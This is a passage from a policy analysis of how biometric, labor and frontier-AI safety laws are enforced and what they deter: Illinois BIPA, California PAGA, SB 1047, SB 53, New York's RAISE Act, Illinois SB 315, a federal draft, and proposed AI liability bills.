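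It is less clear how much the threat of per-scan damages raised settlements. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says that plaintiffs' lawyers used the prospect of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands. The firm, where Goldberg and Hansen also work, defends companies. The best-documented case settled for far less than the theoretical maximum. In 2022 a jury found that the railroad BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver who registered a fingerprint, and the court set damages at $228 million. The judge later vacated the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver.

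That sum and the Pret A Manger settlement are each close to one recovery per person. But two cases can't show what other companies paid to avoid a trial. Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* found that, at the time of writing, only the BNSF case had reached a verdict under BIPA, and all the others had ended in dismissal or settlement. With only one verdict for comparison, a company had little basis for judging whether a demand was reasonable.

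Legal Newsline cites a Chamber of Progress estimate that lawyers earned an average of $11.5 million in fees from BIPA class actions, and hundreds of millions of dollars in total. If the average applied to 2,000 suits, the total would be $23 billion, so the average must come from a few dozen large settlements and is a poor measure of fees in a typical case.

### One recovery per person

In August 2024 Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". The legislature also allowed companies to get consent by electronic signature. It kept the private right of action, the fixed damages, and the rule that plaintiffs need not show harm.

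Duane Morris counted 150 new class actions in 2025, 65% fewer than in 2024. The total value of settlements fell by about a third, from $206 million to $136.6 million. The firm credits the amendment and thinks plaintiffs' lawyers moved on to statutes that might pay better. If so, other companies have faced some of the suits that Illinois employers avoided.

The amendment probably wasn't the only cause of the drop in BIPA complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low* (2024) counted 13 federal complaints in the first quarter of 2024, months before the amendment, down from an average of 22 per quarter in 2023. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also pointed to other factors.

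The legislature did not specify whether the new limit applied to suits already in court. Most federal trial judges who considered the question decided that it didn't, including one who had first ruled the other way. On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. According to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026), the court relied on the fact that the legislature had amended the section on damages but not the section on what companies must do. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies generally applies to pending cases.

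State courts can still disagree, since a federal court's reading of Illinois law doesn't bind them. The law firm Thompson Coburn noted after the ruling that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. The ruling may also keep some smaller cases in state courts, because a defendant can move many class actions to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake.

Limiting recovery to once per person greatly reduces what an employer could owe. *Union Pacific Loses Bid To Block BIPA Class Claims* (Bott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge allowed more than 22,000 truck drivers to proceed as a class against the railroad. At one recovery each, Union Pacific could owe a large but calculable sum, between $22 million and $110 million.

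Limiting each person to one recovery protects a company with millions of users much less. Apple faces a class action on behalf of an estimated 6.5 million people in Illinois, who allege that its Photos app scanned faces without their consent. At $5,000 each, the damages would be $32.5 billion. Apple argues that the data doesn't count as a biometric identifier because nobody could use it to reconstruct a face and it isn't linked to a name. An AI bill with fixed damages per user would expose the company behind a popular chatbot to similarly large claims, even if each user could recover only once.

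Clearview AI, which sells a service for identifying people from photographs, faced possible damages greater than it could pay. It offered the people suing it a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the deal. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* that the judges thought the deal's main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later.

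### Withheld products and changed conduct

Private suits do not seem to fully explain why companies withheld products, because some withheld them from Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, as well as from Illinois. Sony refused to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes faces, in Illinois. But when Google released a feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, it left out both states, four years before Texas first sued anyone under its law. Meta turned off some camera effects in both states in May 2022, three months after Texas sued it, although it said the effects did not use facial recognition.

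One large public suit can apparently deter a company as much as many private ones. At $25,000 per violation, a feature with a million Texan users could in theory lead to $25 billion in penalties. Anja Lambrecht, interviewed in Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, warns that consumers can lose out when a company disables features they value. The loss is probably small for a selfie game and larger for a tool that people use every day, but a list of withheld products doesn't show how large it is.

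There is also some evidence that suits changed how companies behave. In 2022 Clearview settled a separate BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop offering its face database to most private businesses nationwide. A private suit under one state's law thus restricted an AI product across the country, through the settlement terms rather than through damages.

Disputes over consent also show how easy compliance can be. In a case against Amazon's photo service, the company pointed to its terms of service, but the court found that they never mentioned facial recognition or biometric data. The case took more than five years to be certified as a class action, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Photos biometric privacy lawsuit certified as class action*. Amazon identified nearly 340,000 accounts that might be covered, so an omission that a few sentences could have fixed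 may cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

Counts of suits and settlements don't show how many companies started asking for consent. A better study would sample employers with fingerprint clocks in Illinois and Texas and compare how many asked their workers for consent before and after the *Rosenbach* decision. If the number rose much more in Illinois than in Texas, the private suits were probably part of the reason.

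Even in that study, the effect of who may sue would be hard to isolate. Illinois requires written consent, which Texas doesn't, and the possible penalty per violation is at least five times higher in Texas. A different Texas attorney general might never have sued Meta. National companies also tend to use one policy everywhere, so a suit in Illinois can change what they do in Texas.

### Suing on the state's behalf in California

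California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), passed in 2003, lets workers sue employers for penalties that the state could otherwise collect. Lawmakers adopted it because the state's labor agencies didn't have enough staff to enforce the labor code. A worker first sends a notice to the state and the employer. If the state doesn't take up the case within about two months, the worker can sue over violations against coworkers as well. The state originally received 75% of the penalties and the workers 25%.

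The usual penalty was $100 per worker per pay period. An employer with 500 workers and 26 pay periods a year could owe $1.3 million for one mistake repeated all year. Before the law's 2024 reform, lawyers sent the state several thousand notices a year, far more than it could investigate.

Employers complained that penalties piled up for technical errors and that lawyers gained more than workers did. They also objected that a worker who had suffered one kind of violation could sue over others that affected only coworkers. Labor groups replied that PAGA was one of the few ways to enforce wage laws for large groups of workers. Many employers require workers to sign arbitration agreements that rule out class actions, but these can't fully block PAGA suits.

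Business groups qualified a measure for the November 2024 ballot that would have replaced PAGA with enforcement by the state. They withdrew it after reaching a deal with labor groups and Governor Newsom. Under the resulting reform, workers can generally sue only over the kinds of violations they experienced themselves, and their share of the penalties rises to 35%. Courts can now issue injunctions.

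The reform's most useful provision is a discount for employers that try to comply. An employer generally owes at most 15% of the penalty if it took "all reasonable steps", such as auditing its payroll, training supervisors and correcting mistakes, before receiving a notice or a request for records. The cap is 30% if it takes those steps within 60 days after a notice. In the example above, the $1.3 million penalty would fall to $195,000 or $390,000. Smaller employers can also propose a plan to the state for fixing the violations.

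The discount gives employers a reason to look for violations before anyone sues, and workers keep their right to sue. It works best for recurring mistakes, because an employer can find most of them by checking a month of pay records. Fingerprint scans are similar, since they happen every day and the people affected are easy to identify. An AI catastrophe would be rare and enormous, so a developer could not audit past disasters to learn which precautions work, and a 60-day period for fixing the problem would begin too late.

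## Enforcement by attorneys general in SB 1047, SB 53 and later frontier AI laws

Only California's attorney general can collect penalties from a company that breaks SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. In contrast, California lets workers sue for labor penalties on the state's behalf. After SB 53, New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and two members of Congress drafted a federal version. SB 53 and these later measures all borrow from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. They differ on whether the government can act before anyone is hurt and on how much a large developer could have to pay.

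### How the enforcement clause in SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power.

In June, as the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) then stood, developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model either had no hazardous capabilities or had enough safeguards. They also had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. If the attorney general sued over any violation, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. An injunction was harder to get. A judge could grant one, or order the developer to delete the model, only after death,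 injury, theft or damage to property, or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety. (A separate clause allowed an order to shut a model down as "other relief", without repeating that condition.)

The final text of California's SB 1047 replaced reasonable assurance with a duty of reasonable care. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model while such a risk remained. A court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

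The final text also limited the penalty of 10% or 30% to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and it removed the mention of harm from the clause on injunctions. Suppose a developer spent $200 million on computing power and never wrote a safety plan, but nothing went wrong. Under the June text, it could have owed $20 million, but a judge probably couldn't have blocked the release. Under the final text, it would have owed no such penalty, but the attorney general could have asked a judge to order it to write the plan or withhold the model.

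News reports simplified the attorney general's powers. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had persuaded the state to remove language about legal action by the attorney general against companies in breach, but the final text still let the attorney general sue over any violation. IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* more accurately described a power to seek injunctions and to sue if a company's AI caused mass harm, but didn't make clear that an injunction required no harm.

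In his veto message for SB 1047, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even in low-risk uses and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. In the quoted passages, he did not criticize enforcement by the attorney general, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors should be severe, "clear and enforceable". Even so, the penalties in SB 53, which he signed the next year, were much smaller than those in SB 1047.

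### What counts as a violation of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with over $500 million in annual revenue, can owe a penalty for four kinds of breach:

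- It fails to publish or submit a required document, such as the safety plan that the law calls a "frontier AI framework" or the report due when it releases a model.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith doesn't count.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.
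- It fails to follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

The fourth breach depends on what the developer promised. A company whose framework commits it to testing for five dangerous capabilities breaks the law if it tests for only four, while a rival that promised three tests and ran all three does not, even though it knows less about its model. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little. It limits this incentive somewhat by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover and by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the committee's analysis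 confirms that the bill sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain.

SB 53 also doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer releases six models and skips the same promised test each time, a court could find one violation or six. The Illinois Supreme Court's ruling that White Castle violated the state's biometric law with every fingerprint scan shows how much money can depend on the answer. Only the attorney general can recover the penalty under SB 53, so private lawyers can't use that uncertainty to demand a settlement. City attorneys and district attorneys, who enforce some other California laws, can't recover it either.

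According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, and it dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the definition of covered models. In the final law, a state department only recommends changes to the legislature.

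### Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation

SB 53 does let employees who work on critical safety risks at frontier developers sue privately. They can sue if their employer illegally punishes them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If the suit succeeds, the judge can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

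Suppose a tester tells the attorney general that her company skipped a biological weapons test it had promised in its framework, and the company fires her a week later. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. While the case is pending, a judge can order the company to take her back if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and that order stays in force during any appeal.

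The order would protect her job but leave the model on the market. Her suit could still help enforcement, because the attorney general might never have heard about the missing test without her. The suit fits Fukuyama's argument for private suits in employment law.

The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection, although developers may hire outside experts to test their models. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53's protection doesn't cover anyone who goes to a journalist.

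### What happens to existing tort claims

SB 1047 and SB 53 both provide, in almost identical sentences, that their duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A person injured by an AI system can therefore still sue for negligence, even if the developer has complied with SB 53. An early version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, had the same wording.

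SB 53 may still give injured people evidence that a developer was careless, because their lawyers can compare what the developer promised in its framework with what it did. SB 1047 would have helped them more by making reasonable care a statutory duty, since California courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as a sign of negligence. In SB 53, the legislature mentions "due care" only in the introductory findings, where it says safety will depend partly on developers taking it. Failing to take due care isn't among the breaches that can lead to a penalty.

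Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists liability for AI developers among SB 1047's most controversial provisions and notes that the bill's successors in California, New York and Michigan dropped it. SB 1047 let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, but gave the public no right to sue over the new duty of care. Dropping the liability provision left ordinary tort claims as they were.

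### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before taking effect. The early Senate version barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this ban "strict liability", but it is closer to negligence because a court would have to decide how much risk was reasonable.

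Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendments reduced the penalties, brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 1, 2027. The amended penalty clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, lists the same four breaches as SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

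Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits. The audits begin in 2028 and should make it harder to hide a skipped test, because an outside auditor will check the work even if no employee speaks up.

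In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, has similar duties on frameworks, reports and incidents. It would also require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, and both federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions.

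| | Who sues | When | For what breach | Remedy | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general | Any violation for an injunction; harm or imminent risk for the main penalty | Any duty, including reasonable care | Injunction, penalties, damages | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | After a breach, even without harm | Missing document, false statement, unreported incident, broken framework | Penalty | $1 million per violation |
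| RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general | After a breach, even without harm | The same four | Penalty | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | After a breach, even without harm | Similar duties, plus audits from 2028 | Penalty | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal and state attorneys general | After a breach, even without harm | Similar duties, plus audits every six months | Fine, injunction | $1 million per violation per day |

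CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the more modest ones, which became law, match what the industry already does. The histories of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit this pattern. Each state dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, dropped the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, and cut the proposed maximum penalty by at least 90%. Under California's SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

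### Who could stop a release

SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a release, and an opponent of AI can't use its penalty provisions to stop one. There is also no approval to challenge. A developer must publish its report before or when it releases a model, but the penalty for failing to do so is a fine, not an order to wait. New York's law is similar, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the law creates no private right of action.

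SB 53 may leave an opening for private suits. Only the attorney general can seek its penalty, but the law doesn't expressly bar all private suits, and it preserves existing remedies. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property seek an injunction against a business practice that breaks another law. A subscriber might argue that she paid for a chatbot because of safety promises that the developer then ignored. She would have to show that she lost money because of the breach, which most opponents of AI couldn't do. A court might also decide that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. A legislature could settle the question by expressly allowing or barring such suits.

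SB 1047 would have carried more risk of delay. The attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a release because it posed an "unreasonable risk", even if the developer had run every test in its plan. Experts could have disagreed for months about whether a risk was unreasonable, as they do about whether an environmental study covered enough. Neighbors and competitors couldn't have brought the case, so SB 1047 would not have recreated CEQA's system of private challenges. But the attorney general alone could have delayed a release by persuading a judge to grant a preliminary injunction.

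The federal draft gives judges narrower questions to decide but allows more attorneys general to sue. Most of its duties are specific, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, so a developer should usually be able to end a dispute by producing the document. However, auditors would also assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If attorneys general could seek an injunction over that assessment, courts would again have to decide disputes about adequacy. Up to fifty state attorneys general could bring cases, including some whose voters want AI stopped. Congress could reduce this danger by sending all such cases to a single court or by limiting injunctions to clearly defined duties.

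### How much a $1 million cap deters

Large frontier developers under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of sales.

Suppose a test promised in a framework costs $10 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught skipping it, a single $1 million penalty would leave the company $9 million better off. The attorney general would have to prove more than ten separate violations to make skipping the test unprofitable, or more than twenty if the chance of being caught were 50%. If skipping the test also gave the company a month's lead over a rival, it would gain far more than the cost of the test.

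Adding the other states' penalties changes little. If the same breach counted as one violation in each state and drew the maximum for a repeat offender in New York and Illinois, the company would owe $7 million. Audits raise the chance of detection but not the maximum penalty. If they raised that chance from 10% to 80%, the expected cost of a $3 million penalty would rise from $300,000 to $2.4 million, still well below the cost of the test.

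SB 1047's percentage-based penalties could have been much larger than SB 53's. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million. But after the August amendments, the state could have collected it only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Under SB 53, the state can collect a penalty even if the breach hurt no one. SB 53's penalty is therefore more useful for enforcing duties to publish and report, but much less useful for deterring a reckless release.

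The federal draft's daily fines would matter most for continuing breaches. If a company left its framework unpublished for a year, the maximum fine would be $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue for the $20 billion company and 73% for one with $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum nonetheless thinks the draft may be less strict than the state laws, because it reads the draft as capping fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws don't clearly set such a limit. Which law is stricter therefore depends on how state courts count violations. If a year of not publishing is a single violation in California, the federal maximum is 365 times higher.

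If an attorney general accuses a developer of lying about catastrophic risk, the publicity could worry customers, insurers and investors, and may cost the company more than the penalty. A company with $20 billion in annual sales would lose $100 million if sales fell by 0.5%, a hundred times the maximum penalty. The 0.5% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the effect. Business customers who care about security might be more likely to leave than people who use a chatbot for homework, who might not notice the accusation.

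SB 53 also keeps much of the most damaging information from the public. Incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries, but without naming the developers. Companies can also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. So a developer that reports a serious incident may get little bad publicity unless the attorney general sues or someone leaks the report. Some secrecy is justified, because companies might report less if every incident made headlines, and details of a security failure could help an attacker. But it also means that publicity can't fully make up for the low cap on penalties.

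An injunction would close more of the gap, because a company can't pay a fee and continue. If it earns $30 million a month by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, paying $1 million is a good deal. If a judge orders it to finish the tests first, it loses the early revenue, and ignoring the order would put it in contempt of court. A power to enforce specific promises in a framework would deter much more than the current penalty, and a company that keeps its promises would have little to fear from it. But it would further strengthen the incentive to promise little, so it would work best alongside minimum requirements for the tests.

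### Relying on elected officials

All these laws depend heavily on an attorney general's willingness to act. Attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois are elected, so they may be reluctant to sue a major local employer. A case over a missed test might bring in only $1 million, which makes a large consumer fraud case more attractive. Texas took more than a decade to bring its first suit under its biometric privacy law. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a whistleblower's report or explain a decision not to sue, and no one else can collect the penalty.

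An official can also enforce the law too aggressively or selectively. An attorney general running for governor might sue a company whose chief executive supports an opponent, and ignore the same breach at a supporter's company. Developers publish frameworks with many promises, so a motivated attorney general may find a broken one at any developer. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the New York law gives state executive agencies significant authority at the expense of legislative oversight.

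Supporters of attorney-general-only enforcement can answer that a public office can let a company correct an honest mistake, as Goldberg and Hansen argue. An attorney general who sues for political reasons still has to prove a violation to a judge, and the low cap on penalties limits the harm from such a suit, though it also weakens deterrence. California's suit against OpenAI also suggests that the state is willing to challenge a large local company.

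Having several enforcers partly addresses the concern that an attorney general won't act. A developer that offers its model nationwide will have to satisfy the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. If each had an independent 30% chance of pursuing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 66%. The real figure is probably lower because their decisions aren't independent. All three states lean toward the same party, and their offices may rely on the same evidence or wait for each other to act first.

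Legislatures could make an attorney general's inaction easier to see. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. If the office described forty credible whistleblower reports in a year when it filed no lawsuits, legislators would have grounds to ask why. They would learn more if the law also required the office to disclose how many investigations it had opened and how many companies had corrected a violation.

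### Federal preemption

Congress could replace the state laws before New York and Illinois have much experience with theirs. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that promised a legislative framework, which the White House released in March 2026, according to Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*. In it, the White House asks for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt, or override, state regulation of AI. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026, which helps explain why developers want a single national rule.

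In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The later Great American AI Act is narrower. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing a law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after release, and apply laws that aren't specific to AI.

The federal law would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California's SB 53 already says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. State attorneys general would lose the penalties under their own laws but could seek injunctions under the federal one. That could strengthen a state's enforcement, since SB 53 gives California's attorney general no express power to seek an injunction over a developer's safety duties. State attorneys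 general could also act if a federal administration that dislikes AI regulation chose not to enforce the law.

Even without preemption, companies may treat the state laws as a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's data protection law. SB 53 also lets developers avoid duplicate incident reports. If the Office of Emergency Services approves a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, a developer can choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53, so the state can still seek a penalty.

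Laws that cover both development and release are harder to classify under the federal draft. A state could probably still require a chatbot to tell users that it isn't human. But a law requiring a company to retrain the chatbot so that it stops encouraging self-harm might count as regulating development, even though the harm occurs after release. Ordinary negligence suits should survive because negligence law applies to everyone. A state statute that made AI developers specially liable for careless training would be much more vulnerable to preemption. A legislature could reduce that risk by basing liability on releasing the model or on the harm it causes.

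## Bills that would let private parties sue or widen tort liability

SB 53 and the laws modeled on it leave compensation for injuries to ordinary tort law, under which the victim usually has to prove negligence. Other bills would make such suits easier to win, or let users sue over a breach of the statute itself. This approach has support in both parties. In October 2026 the White House said it preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Most chatbot bills still rely on attorneys general, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) counts a "significant subset" that would create private rights of action.

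The bills differ widely in what a plaintiff would have to prove. Under one model bill, a victim would have to show only that an AI model caused a catastrophe. The main federal bill would require proof of a defect, carelessness or a broken promise about the product. A New Jersey bill might let a user collect $5,000 because a company kept chats too long.

### Catastrophes without proof of fault

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has written a model bill for any state to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", the legal category that covers blasting with dynamite. This would settle by statute whether an activity that affects hundreds of millions of people can belong in that category. A frontier developer would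 have to pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, however careful it had been.

The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Suppose criminals use a model to make a poison that kills 120 people. The families would have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not that the developer had tested it badly. If the poison killed 90 people and caused no other harm, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect.

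Deaths from separate incidents also count if they total 100 within twelve months, even if they involve several of a developer's models. For a chatbot with 500 million users, that is one death for every 5 million users. A series of suicides could therefore qualify as a catastrophe if courts found that the chatbot had caused them. The first family to sue could hardly know whether 99 others could also prove that the chatbot caused a death, and the bill has no procedure for finding out.

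Only people who suffer catastrophic harm could sue, alone or as a class, so a resident who feared a new model could not. The bill mentions injunctions only among the attorney general's powers. It is unclear what the attorney general could ask a judge to forbid, because the bill makes developers liable for catastrophes but sets no safety duties they could breach beforehand. A judge would probably hesitate to block a release that the statute permits, but the injunction clause doesn't require harm to come first. A legislature adopting the bill should specify what these injunctions could cover.

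Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Terms of service couldn't require them to use private arbitration, which R Street expects to be one of the obstacles that keep many AI claims out of court.

The Future of Life Institute's main argument, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" when the facts are held in a few companies' laboratories. That overstates the problem, because plaintiffs can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery can expose what a company knew about a danger, which is itself an argument for private suits. But strict liability could make discovery less revealing, because if carelessness doesn't matter, the developer can object that its internal arguments over safety are irrelevant.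 Families who want those documents could add a negligence claim, which the bill preserves.

Strict liability may also deter less than negligence when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. In the earlier example of a $2 trillion disaster, a developer with $1 trillion would decline a $500 million safety measure under strict liability but adopt it under negligence, because doing so would save it $1 billion a year. That assumes plaintiffs can always prove carelessness. If they could prove it less than half the time, the saving would fall below $500 million and the developer would decline the measure under negligence too. The case for strict liability in the largest disasters therefore depends heavily on whether the institute is right about the evidence.

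Opponents can also quote the institute's summary, which describes a single failure as causing harm that no "insurer can absorb". If that is true, a developer can't buy full protection, and each release puts the whole company at risk. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set aside money, so victims of the worst disasters might collect only a small part of their losses. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a panel in Washington discussed one remedy in October 2026, mandatory insurance that would draw on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents. The objection is weaker near the bottom of the bill's range, because the largest developers could pay for $1 billion of property damage without an insurer.

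#### Released weights and small firms

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. The ARCH Act would make such a developer strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or by a version someone else derived from it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user or repair a faulty safeguard. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do either for the copies that other people hold. It also earns nothing directly from those copies, so it can't raise the price to cover the damages it expects to pay. Liability could therefore lead companies to release a paid model but withhold a free one with the same risks and benefits. Researchers and start-ups that build on free models would bear much of that loss.

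Supporters can answthat the inability to recall a model is a good reason to make its developer consider the risk before publishing it. The clause would also help victims when several parties have modified an open model, which Keith's panelists said makes liability harder to establish. The original developer would have to pay even if a later modification had contributed to the disaster. But courts would have to resolve two drafting problems. The bill doesn't define "high-capability AI model", the term for the models the clause covers. It also isn't clear whether the clause extends or shortens an open developer's liability, since the general rule has no five-year limit.

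This bill poses less risk to small firms because it exempts independent businesses that use or build on a frontier model, along with cloud providers, end users and accredited universities. It also voids contracts that require them to cover a frontier developer's liability. Such contracts are a concern because one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

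### Proof of a defect or of carelessness

Most injuries will fall far below the ARCH Act's thresholds. For these, the Future of Life Institute has written a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A plaintiff would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have applied product liability law to software inconsistently, so the classification alone would remove the defense that a model is not a product.

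To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, how the developer protected it against misuse, and whether the tests before release were "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". This list resembles CEQA in that a plaintiff's expert can nearly always think of a test the developer didn't run, just as a neighbor's lawyer can find an impact that a city's environmental report left out. But plaintiffs couldn't sue over a gap in the tests alone, because the model would need to have already hurt them. If they won, they would get whatever the state's product liability law allows, usually money.

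The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could infer that the missing records would have counted against it. This clause would take away much of the $600 million a year that the developer in the earlier example saved by keeping poor logs, while still requiring plaintiffs to prove a defect.

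Small firms are more exposed here than under the ARCH Act. Developers, distributors and businesses that use a defective model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full sum from any of them whose own conduct helped cause the harm. For example, a clinic might connect a defective model to its appointment system and ignore warnings about it. If a patient is injured and the developer is bankrupt, the clinic might have to pay the whole judgment. It could seek the other defendants' shares from them, but it would recover little from the bankrupt developer.

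#### The AI LEAD Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would cover every AI system, from a frontier model to a small company's scheduling tool. A plaintiff could win on any of four grounds:

- The developer designed the system without reasonable care.
- The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.
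- The system didn't live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

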